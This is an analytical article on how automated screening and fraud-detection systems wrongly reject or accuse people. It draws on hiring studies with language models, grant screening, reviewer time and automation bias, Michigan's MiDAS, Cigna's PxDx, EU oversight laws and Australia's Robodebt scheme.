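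Buying from different vendors may not solve the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models from five companies rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. They defined an error as the difference between a model's rating and a human's. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. More accurate models had more similar errors. Some of this agreement may come from the human ratings, since an unusual human rating makes all the models look wrong in the same direction.

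They then simulated 20 employers with the same vacancy, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. With one shared model, it would be 75%, because all 20 employers would interview the same people. The models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones probably make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes could be even more alike.

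Employers still have to fill their jobs, so sharing a screening system changes who gets hired more than how many people do. Kim and colleagues simulated a market with 60 applicants and 30 jobs. When all the employers used one model, the people who found work got jobs with employers they liked better, because the highest-ranked applicants received several offers and could choose between them. A shared model also reduced the advantage of sending out many applications. Applying to 30 employers instead of one made a person about twice as likely to find a job, compared with seven times as likely when employers ranked applicants at random.

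The measure of how well applicants did covers only those who got a job. If sending more applications helps less, an applicant the shared model wrongly ranks low has less chance of getting around the mistake. One such dispute is *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a man rejected for more than 100 jobs sued a software vendor. In the simulation, the best-qualified applicants were less likely to find work when employers shared one randomly chosen model than under the other language-model arrangements. They did best when employers used the latest models from several companies, so accuracy helped even though these models made similar errors.

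### People whom recruiters overlook

Automated screening can also reduce wrongful rejections, because human recruiters miss many good candidates. A 2024 study that Li and colleagues cite found that recruiters for software engineering jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on each CV. In Li and colleagues' own data, the company hired about 10% of the applicants whom its human screeners chose for interview, and they estimated that it would have hired 32% of those chosen by a conventional algorithm.

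Many of the algorithm's choices were never interviewed, so that estimate assumes they would have done as well as interviewed applicants with similar CVs. It also defines success as receiving and accepting an offer, and offers depend on the company's own interviewers. For the few people with performance ratings, the algorithm's scores seemed to predict good work better than those of a model that copied the recruiters.

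A randomised experiment on interviews provides stronger evidence. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) worked with a recruitment company that was filling customer service jobs, which were entry-level positions in the Philippines according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). Either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent conducted each interview, and human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that the main comparison covers 53,660 applications.

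Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer than those interviewed by humans, and 17% more likely to be in the job after 30 days. The people hired were no less productive. Since the two groups of applicants were equally good on average, some capable applicants must have missed out on an offer because a human interviewed them. The AI only gathered information in this experiment, so the result doesn't show that software would be better at rejecting people.

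Avery and colleagues compared how professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool scored the same interviews. About a year later, they looked up the applicants on LinkedIn, including people with low scores, whose outcomes an employer would normally never see.

When the AI's score was higher by one standard deviation (a common measure of spread), the chance of having found a new job or role was 7.2 percentage points higher. For the recruiters' scores, the difference was 3.9 points. The AI also put more women near the top. Men made up 42% of its top tenth, compared with 63% of the recruiters' top tenth.

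Neither score predicted individual outcomes well. The AI scores accounted for about 2% of the variation in who found a new job or role, and the recruiters' scores for less than 1%. An employer that rejected everyone below a cutoff on either score would have turned away many people who soon found work elsewhere. This outcome measure may also favour the AI. Other employers used the same platform, so some applicants may have found jobs partly because a similar tool rated them highly. Avery and colleagues did not measure how well anyone performed in the advertised jobs.

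### Counting the good proposals that software missed

Research funding has a similar surplus of applicants, but experts sometimes read every application, so wrongful rejections can be counted directly, at least by the experts' standards. Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026), in *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, tested two automated filters on 959 proposals to a national programme in India. A committee had already sent 323 on to peer review and rejected the other 636. One filter looked for keywords that people had chosen for the programme. The other used a language model to judge whether each proposal fitted the programme's themes.

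| | Keyword filter | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Selected proposals it missed, out of 323 | 68 (21%) | 175 (54%) |
| Rejected proposals it let through, out of 636 | 115 | 96 |
| Agreement with the committee | 80.9% | 71.7% |

Using the language model instead of the keywords would have spared the peer reviewers 19 unsuitable proposals but lost 107 suitable ones. Rejecting every proposal would have matched the committee's decisions 66.3% of the time.

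If the agency had used the language model first and shown the committee only the proposals it passed, the committee would have seen 244 and approved 148. That might have looked like a reasonable result, and nobody would have known about the other 175.

The experiment is a poor guide to language models in general. Nagarajappa and colleagues don't name the model, and they made the filter stricter by adding rules that excluded proposals containing certain phrases. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement with expert reviewers varied substantially across models and prompts. It also points out that nobody knows how good the experts are at choosing the best proposals.

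A funder can use such a model without letting it reject applicants on its own. La Caixa, a Spanish foundation, sends the proposals that its language model scores lowest to two human experts for a quick review. It rejects a proposal at that stage only if both experts agree that it is weak, according to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026). This takes far less work than a full review of every proposal, but the experts can keep good proposals from being rejected only if they judge each one independently.

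### Interviewing some of the rejected applicants

An employer can measure its wrongful rejections by interviewing a random sample of the people its filter rejects. The filter in the first example rejected 430 people, 25 of them qualified. Interviewing 20 of the 430 would be too few to judge the filter, because the sample would include about one qualified person on average, and none about 30% of the time.

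A large employer or a vendor can pool results from many vacancies. With 100 vacancies like this one, it could interview four rejected applicants for each, or 400 in all, and expect to find about 23 who were qualified. It could then be 95% confident that the filter rejects between 15 and 35 qualified people per vacancy. The interviewers shouldn't know which candidates the filter rejected, and those candidates should have a real chance of getting the job.

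At £50 an interview, the exercise would cost £200 per vacancy. An employer that already has 25 good candidates gains little from it. Most of the benefit goes to future applicants and to other employers that use the same software. A vendor could spread the cost across all its clients, but it has little reason to do so unless they ask for the results.

Interviews are an imperfect test of who is qualified. An employer could also follow rejected applicants' later careers, as Avery and colleagues did, but this raises privacy concerns and shows only whether someone else hired them.

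Li and colleagues tested a more selective approach that might appeal more to employers. Their second algorithm gives extra credit to applicants whose estimated chance of being hired is uncertain. Suppose it estimates one applicant's chance at 30%, give or take 2 points, and another's at 25%, give or take 10. A conventional algorithm would choose the first applicant, but this one compares the top of each range, 32% and 35%, and chooses the second. It then uses the result to improve later estimates.

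The researchers estimated that the company would have hired 27% of this algorithm's choices, 5 points fewer than with the conventional algorithm but far more than the recruiters' 10%. The share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic would have been 24.3%, compared with 9.4% under the recruiters and 4.2% under the conventional algorithm. So an employer might be able to learn about the people it usually rejects and still choose better than its recruiters do. But the method doesn't replace a random sample, because the people it picks are not typical of everyone the filter rejects.

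### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year (Mayuga, 2025). Employers must also publish information about the audit and tell candidates that they use such a tool.

The auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects in each sex, race and ethnicity group, then divides each group's share by the highest group's share. A result below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination, according to AI Audits USA.

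This calculation doesn't involve anyone's qualifications, so a tool that scored applicants at random could pass. An employer can also raise the ratio by rejecting more people. If a tool advances 40% of one group and 28% of another, the ratio is 0.7. Cutting the first group's rate to 35% raises the ratio to 0.8 without helping anyone in the second.

The audits can also miss the discrimination they are meant to find. Across the pymetrics data, Black applicants passed at about 90% of the rate for white applicants, which would not raise concern. When Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, about one in ten had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a statistically significant gap. Those positions received about a quarter of Black candidates' applications. The city's official example appears to combine data from several employers, which could hide such differences. A low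 ratio is a good reason to check whether qualified applicants were rejected, though it doesn't prove that they were.

An auditor who also had results from a random sample of rejected applicants could estimate how many qualified people the tool rejected, overall and in each group. That would make the audit more expensive, and small groups would need larger samples.

The city has struggled to enforce even the existing requirements. The New York State Comptroller audited its enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In the audit, published in December 2025, the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller also criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy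 of its reviews. The city found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17 potential breaches, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

Employers also have some freedom to decide whether the law covers their software, which makes it hard to tell compliance from avoidance. Penalties range from $500 for a first violation to $1,500 a day, but they will deter only employers that expect the city to detect violations.

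Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned discriminatory uses, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). These rules may expose unequal treatment, but an employer can follow them without finding out how many qualified people it rejects.

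## What human reviewers do when cases are many

Operators often answer complaints about automated mistakes by saying that employees check the software's output. Michigan gives this answer about MiCARA, its tool for finding food assistance errors. The protection such a check provides depends partly on how much time the employee has for each case.

### Minutes per case

The average time per case is the reviewers' total time divided by the number of cases. Ten reviewers who each spend six hours a day on cases have 3,600 minutes a day between them. That allows 12 minutes per case at 300 cases a day, three minutes at 1,200, and 30 seconds at 7,200.

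An operator that insists on 12 minutes per case must hire more people or let a queue build up. If 330 cases arrive each day and the staff finish 300, the queue will hold 6,000 cases after 200 working days. Someone whose payments stopped when the software flagged their case would then wait 20 working days for a reviewer to open it.

Agreeing with the software is also usually quicker than disagreeing. Suppose confirming a flag takes one minute, but overturning one takes 15 because the reviewer has to phone someone and write down reasons. A reviewer who must finish 100 cases in six hours has time to overturn at most 18. If 60 of the flags are wrong, at least 42 people will be wrongly refused, however conscientious the reviewer is.

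Proper review can still require only a small staff. In the first worked example, one and a half full-time employees could spend five minutes on each of the 28,800 flags over a year.

### How Michigan automated accusations of fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. It replaced a 30-year-old mainframe and was intended partly to save money by eliminating more than 400 jobs, about a third of the agency's staff, according to Charette in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*. Bridge Michigan reports that the agency laid off 400 employees a year before it installed the system.

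MiDAS looked for conflicts between claimants' weekly earnings reports and employers' quarterly ones. Metro Times' *Criminalizing the unemployed* (2015) describes a hearing at which a lawyer showed that, to compare them, the system had divided the quarter's wages by 13 and assigned the same amount to every week.

Someone who starts a job on 14 February at $1,000 a week would earn about $6,500 by the end of March. MiDAS would spread that over the quarter as $500 a week, so she would appear to have had wages in January, when she was out of work and entitled to benefits. The woman at the hearing had started her job on 14 February, and the agency wanted $2,200 in benefits back from her, plus $9,000 in penalties. Her employer's representative confirmed that there was no record of her working before that date, and the judge dismissed the fraud claim.

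An overpayment is fraud only if the claimant meant to deceive. MiDAS inferred intent from a questionnaire using fixed if-then rules called logic trees. It found fraud when claimants didn't return the questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers, according to the case summary in Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). Courthouse News reports that one claimant received a form letter with a question about whether she had intentionally provided false information to obtain benefits. Choosing "I needed the money" from a menu could lead to an accusation, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan unemployment system designed to slow payments working all too well*.

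The agency usually posted its notices to claimants' online accounts, often long after they had stopped receiving benefits and no longer had a reason to log in. In *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases* (2016), the bankruptcy lawyer Andrew Gerdes argues that nobody who wanted to inform claimants would have done this. But missed notices may not explain every unanswered questionnaire. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2022), the judge noted that someone had checked the accounts of all four remaining plaintiffs around the time the notices arrived. He had also found the forms constitutionally deficient.

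State law allowed a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. In Gerdes's example, a $6,000 overpayment becomes a debt of $30,000. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds, and it usually argued that bankruptcy should not cancel the debt.

Charette reports that the number of people suspected of fraud rose fivefold and that the agency's funds from fraud findings and fines grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in just over a year. In the threshold formula, W is what a wrongful decision costs the operator. If a wrongful accusation brings in money, W is negative, and an operator that considers only its own finances does best by accusing everyone.

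The agency's officials may not have intended that, but Government Technology reports that agency records show they should have known about a problem with the system's data more than a year before they stopped the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015.

### What the 93%, 85% and 70% measure

The agency later reviewed the fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. News reports have given several different error rates because they describe different sets of cases:

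| Fraud findings reviewed | Number | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by computer alone, first results | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Made by computer alone, final results | 40,195 | About 34,200 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | About 9,900 | 44% |
| Final results for both kinds together | 62,784 | 43,928 | 70% |

The first results became public around the turn of 2017, when the Associated Press (2017) reported the 93% figure. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the final results, including the 85% and 44% figures, that August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The exact total comes from MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). The 70% in WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* combines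 decisions that no employee had examined with decisions that an investigator had, so 85% is the best figure for automatic decisions alone. If the 40,195 cases include the first 22,427, the agency reversed about 74% of the rest.

The figures in the table are counts of cases, and some people had more than one. The 62,784 cases involved 49,910 people, so if reversals were spread evenly, the agency cleared about 35,000 people. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr) gives the often-repeated figure of 40,000 people wrongly accused, which is probably a little high. It matches the number of residents whose cases the agency said it was reviewing in February 2017. The table excludes the 4,955 fraud cases that had already gone through appeals.

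A reversal also doesn't mean that the claimant was owed the money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. This is roughly what one would expect if the system mistook overpayments for fraud. Metro Times reports that Michigan overpaid about $266 million in 2009, of which a legislative analysis attributed only $25.9 million to fraud. A system that treated every overpayment as fraud would have mislabeled about 90% of the money.

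### Why investigators still got 44% wrong

Human review may have helped, since the error rate was lower among cases referred to an investigator. But the agency didn't choose those cases at random, and the evidence of fraud in them may have been stronger to begin with. The reasons for the reversals are better evidence of what the investigators could and couldn't catch.

By May 2017, the agency had reviewed 14,454 findings with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of the reversals, the original finding had relied on wages averaged over a quarter. The US Department of Labor had since disallowed this method, and the agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Some of those claimants may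 have been hiding earnings, but the agency no longer had acceptable evidence of it.

An investigator who sees a made-up weekly wage and doesn't know where it came from can study the file for an hour and still reach the wrong answer. All the other reasons together led to the reversal of only about 13% of the findings reviewed. The most common was that the agency had reached the claimant and learned something new, so a phone call at the start might have prevented many of those accusations.

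The agency probably could have staffed such calls. If each of the 62,784 cases had taken an hour, about 20 full-time employees could have handled them over the 22 months of automatic decisions. At three hours each, it would have needed about 60, still far fewer than the 400 it had laid off. Instead, much of the work passed to judges. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015.

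The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency kept MiDAS, but trained staff now had to make every fraud decision and contact the claimant or employer if they needed more information, according to its *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). Under a court agreement described in its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency also promised to send notices by post, obtain wage records that it could match to particular weeks, and wait for the result of an appeal before collecting the debt. It refunded more than $20.8 million, and a separate lawsuit ended in a $20 million settlement.

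### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, signed its refusals but spent almost no time on them. In March 2023, Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported for ProPublica on a Cigna system called PxDx. The software compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna considered acceptable for it. When the claim didn't match the list, it went to a company doctor, who could reject a whole batch without opening any patient's file.

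According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of roughly 80 doctors for the two months.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. The company said PxDx was a simple way to check billing codes for common, low-cost procedures and helped doctors get paid faster. It also said the check took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. This is a reasonable point about the severity of the harm, though a patient could still have to pay the bill.

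The 1.2 seconds doesn't show how many of the refusals were wrong. A mismatched code may be a good reason to reject a claim, and software can spot one without a doctor's help. But if the decision needed medical judgement, the doctors can't have exercised it in that time. Either the software was reliable enough to work alone and the signature was a formality, or patients didn't get the review they needed.

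Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims but allowed others to continue, including an argument that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director. At that stage he was deciding only whether the patients had a plausible case.

### Green's survey of human oversight rules

Lawmakers have relied heavily on human reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed that staff could use their discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement without defining the term precisely.

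Green concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. They tend to defer to software even when other evidence contradicts it. This is called automation bias, and training reduces it but doesn't eliminate it. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Explaining the software's reasoning can increase people's trust in bad advice.

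Reviewers who disagree with the software often make decisions worse too. Several American studies found that judges jailed more defendants before trial than the software advised, because they overrode its recommendations to release them. Green argues that checking a prediction can be harder than making one, especially when the operator bought the software because it predicted better than the operator's own staff.

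Green also concludes that oversight rules make faulty systems look safe and shift the blame to junior employees. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had said himself that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would require agencies to justify a system publicly before they use it, instead of relying on staff to catch its mistakes.

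The evidence for the blame-shifting is mainly examples, but they are persuasive, and Michigan's defence of MiCARA fits the pattern. His conclusion about reviewers' ability needs qualifying when the concern is wrongful rejection. Much of the research measures overall accuracy, but many operators ask staff to review only the people the software has flagged, so those reviewers can't wrongly accuse anyone it cleared.

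Of the 28,800 flags in the earlier example, 9,000 were correct and 19,800 were wrong. If reviewers overturn half of the wrong flags and 10% of the correct ones, wrongful rejections fall from 19,800 to 9,900, and the agency misses 900 more frauds. Precision rises from 31% to 45%. Although these reviewers miss half the wrong flags, they clear 11 honest people for every fraud they let through.

If the reviewers instead overturned half of all flags at random, they would also spare 9,900 honest people, but they would let 4,500 frauds through and precision would stay at 31%. The number of flags reviewers overturn therefore can't show how well they distinguish wrong flags from correct ones.

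### Experiments since the survey

Several experiments from 2025 support Green's view that people tend to follow biased or mistaken advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates for 16 occupations, with or without advice from a simulated AI system. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time.

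The participants in that study were not professional recruiters, but experience may not help much. In a similar experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

Wrong advice from a language model can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate, even when the doctors have been trained to use AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases, along with advice from a language model, to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half the doctors got sound advice throughout, and the others got deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The average diagnostic score was 84.9% in the group given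 sound advice and 73.3% in the group given errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the doctors still scored about 62% on those cases, so they must have rejected much of the bad advice. But their checking failed often even with an average of more than ten minutes per case, which makes it a poor substitute for better advice.

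Making corrections easier may help reviewers more than urging them to be careful. Beck and colleagues, in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), asked 2,784 people to check an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. Participants who had to correct the errors they found accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to point them out. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, so an operator that recruits enthusiasts to review its software may miss more errors.

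People add most when they know something the software doesn't. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, but they did better than both when the people alone were more accurate than the AI. Green gives a real example of successful review from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of a risk model's errors. The staff also had details of the call reporting the family.

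### What reviewers need

The best-supported finding is that reviewers need information from outside the software. Michigan's investigators repeated the software's mistakes when they relied on the same averaged wages, and HMRC's payroll check cleared thousands of families because it used records separate from the travel data. The person accused is often the most useful source, and may be able to explain in a sentence what an investigator couldn't work out from the file.

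Hiding the software's assessment at first may also help. Green cites experiments in which people used advice better if they had to reach a preliminary decision before seeing it. The DWP already does something similar with benefit advances by hiding the risk rating from the employee and mixing in randomly chosen requests. An employee who knows that some cases are random has less reason to assume that each one is suspicious.

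Time matters too, mainly because reviewers need a minimum amount of it to judge a case. No one can make a medical judgement in 1.2 seconds, yet Qazi's doctors had plenty of time and still followed some bad advice. Reviewers also need the authority to overturn decisions if they are to protect anyone, but that authority isn't enough. Judges have full authority to ignore risk scores and often use it to jail people the software would release.

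There is less direct evidence about penalties for disagreeing. Beck's experiment suggests that even a little extra work discourages corrections, so a manager's displeasure probably does too. Judging caseworkers by the payment error rate, as some American food assistance offices do, adds to the pressure to agree. An operator could reduce that pressure by checking a sample of confirmed flags as carefully as overturned ones, and by giving reviewers credit for time spent on corrections.

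### Laws that rely on a reviewer

The best-known legal requirement for a human decision-maker is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent.

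The word "solely" gives operators a reason to add a reviewer who approves everything. European regulators have tried to prevent this with guidance, quoted by Green, that oversight must be more than a "token gesture" and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Britain put a similar test into law with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement. But the act also allows many more solely automated decisions, provided people can contest them and ask for a human to intervene.

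In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, had argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. Under the ruling, a bank employee's signature on the refusal is not enough to put the score outside Article 22. The ruling also places duties on the score's vendor, which may be better able than the bank to correct a faulty score. The court didn't specify how much a lender must rely on a score before it counts, so a company can still argue that its staff weigh other things.

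The EU's AI Act sets out the reviewer's role in more detail for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, public benefits and credit. Vendors must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stay aware of automation bias. Operators must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for these uses. The credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud, where wrongful accusations are a particular danger.

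The Platform Work Directive comes closest to the conditions that the evidence supports. It covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their systems, give them the authority to override automated decisions, and protect them from dismissal or discipline for doing so. Workers can ask for a written explanation and a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks.

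Even this directive sets no minimum time for a decision and doesn't require platforms to test whether reviewers catch mistakes. A platform could test them by adding cases to the queue that it knows the software got wrong. If the reviewers approve most of those suspensions, the platform needs to change how they work or stop relying on them.

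## Making the accused prove the mistake: Robodebt and similar schemes

An operator can avoid most of the work of reviewing its flags by asking the people it flags to prove them wrong, and treating those who don't answer as guilty. HMRC and Michigan's unemployment agency did versions of this. In the best-documented case, Robodebt, the Australian government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion of illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*. It pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million.

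### How silence becomes a debt

The operator starts with weak evidence, such as a mismatch between two sets of records. Gathering better evidence would take staff time, so the operator writes to the person instead.

| Step | What the operator does | What the person does or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Two records disagree | Runs an automated comparison | Nothing yet |
| The operator asks for an explanation | Sends a letter | Has to receive it, understand it and believe it |
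| The person has to supply proof | Reads whatever arrives | Looks for old payslips and bank statements |
| The person doesn't reply | Records a debt | Owes the money, sometimes with a penalty |
| The operator collects | Takes it from benefits or wages, or hires a collector | Pays, or starts a dispute |

Suppose an agency sends 1,000 of these letters, half of them to people who owe nothing, and 60% of each group don't reply. The 200 people who reply and owe nothing clear themselves, and everyone else gets a debt. That makes 800 debts, of which 300 are wrong. Not replying isn't evidence that those 300 people owe money, because people who do owe money are just as likely not to reply.

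If the agency had to find evidence before demanding money, it would have to investigate the 600 people who did not respond or drop their cases. Dropping the cases would let 300 people keep money they owed. The agency could reduce that loss by asking employers for the missing records, but it has no financial reason to ask when it can treat silence as proof of a debt.

### Averaging a year's income

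The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid Australian benefits, designed Robodebt to recover money from people who had under-reported their wages. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method. DHS took a person's annual pay from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight they received benefits. If the average was higher, DHS asked the person to show that they hadn't under-reported. If they failed to, it demanded repayment.

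Averaging causes errors because Australian benefits depend on what someone earns in each fortnight. A woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, or A$2,000 a fortnight, then lose her job and claim benefits for the second half. She correctly reports no earnings while on benefits. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work.

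Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. Earnings of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450. Over 13 fortnights, DHS would ask her for A$5,850 that she does not owe.

Suppose a man earned the same A$26,000 entirely while he was on benefits and reported none of it. He was entitled to nothing in those fortnights, so he owes A$6,500. Averaging gives A$5,850 for him as well. No one can distinguish the two of them using the annual total, but their payslips would immediately show the difference.

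The woman's situation was common. Deanna Amato, whose 2019 court case led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful, had worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student benefit. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed official data for the public inquiry and summarised his findings on Austaxpolicy. Among benefit recipients with earnings, income was stable over a year for fewer than 3% of those on youth payments, around 5% of those on Newstart (the main unemployment benefit), and between 5% and 10% of those on parenting payments. Of those whose income varied, more than 90% had periods when it differed from their average by over A$100 a fortnight, and more than 80% had periods when it differed by over A$200.

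Averaging can be reasonable when there is other evidence that someone's pay was regular. Before Robodebt, officials seldom used it, and usually with the recipient's agreement. Robodebt made it the default when people didn't send better information.

That information was often hard to get, because DHS asked about earnings from up to five years earlier. People had given the department the figures it wanted then and had no reason to keep the paperwork. Australia's public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), criticised the "sheer unreasonableness" of this demand in a passage reposted by Self-Employed Australia. Victoria Legal Aid's *Learning from the failures of Robodebt* describes clients hunting for old payslips and bank statements to disprove debts.

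### What officials knew

DHS knew before Robodebt started that its method almost never produced the right debt. In 2014 its analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That doesn't mean that 95% of people owed nothing, since a difference could be small or in the person's favour.

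The same year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that debts calculated by averaging income might not be lawful. DSS told DHS that the plan needed new legislation. In response, DHS removed the word "averaging" from its proposal but kept the method. The version that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 stated that DHS would not change how it assessed income or calculated overpayments.

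In a pilot of 2,600 people in May and June 2015, about 60% didn't respond, far more than the budget plans had assumed. Officials drafted a briefing on the results for the head of DHS, but it did not go forward. By late 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine.

DHS then received several warnings. Colleen Taylor, a DHS compliance officer, told her managers in early 2016 that staff couldn't get the information they needed to calculate debts properly, and a year later she wrote to the head of the department. In March 2017 a tribunal decided that averaging was too little evidence for a debt. DHS didn't appeal, but it kept using averaging. The consultants PwC described the scheme's deficiencies in a report that DHS commissioned but never took delivery of.

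The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, also opened an inquiry in 2017. DSS officials at first withheld the 2014 legal advice and then gave the Ombudsman a false account of how DHS had dealt with it. The Ombudsman's report relied on an assurance from DSS that the scheme was lawful, and both departments later cited the report in their defence. In 2018 a law firm sent DSS new advice on averaging. DSS paid the bill but left the advice in draft, and the debts continued for more than a year.

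DHS announced that about 80% of the initial letters it sent between July and December 2016 had ended in a debt, and critics called the other 20% its error rate. Neither number measured accuracy, because the debts included ones that DHS had calculated by averaging. In the example of 1,000 letters, 80% also end in a debt, but 300 of those 800 debts are wrong.

The government stopped relying solely on averages in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that the practice was unlawful. It closed the scheme in June 2020, cancelled the averaged debts and settled a class action.

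### Indifference, ignorance or intent

Some of those responsible did not know what was wrong. The Royal Commission found no evidence that the two compliance officials behind the original idea knew in 2014 that it was unlawful. The cabinet paper was likely to mislead ministers who read nothing else. When a new head of DHS asked in 2018 whether the department had made an error, its chief lawyer told her it had not.

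DHS had the 95% figure, the pilot and the tribunal's decisions, and it chose not to collect more information, so ignorance can't explain the conduct of the department as a whole. The Royal Commission described a department that focused on savings and numbers and never considered stopping. By July 2017, at least two people had died by suicide, and their families had blamed the scheme. The deaths may have prompted reviews of individual cases, but neither department reviewed how it was raising debts.

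Some officials clearly intended to deceive. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission and reported in March 2026 that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a DHS manager, had intentionally misled DSS officials as they prepared the cabinet proposal in 2015. Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC referred neither for prosecution, because key admissions from its investigation can't be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

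It found that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct as the law defines it. They included Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet, and Kathryn Campbell, who ran DHS until 2017. The Royal Commission had concluded that Morrison allowed cabinet to be misled by failing to make an obvious inquiry, and that Campbell knew the paper was misleading and stayed silent. The two inquiries addressed different questions, so a finding of no corruption doesn't settle whether someone did their job properly.

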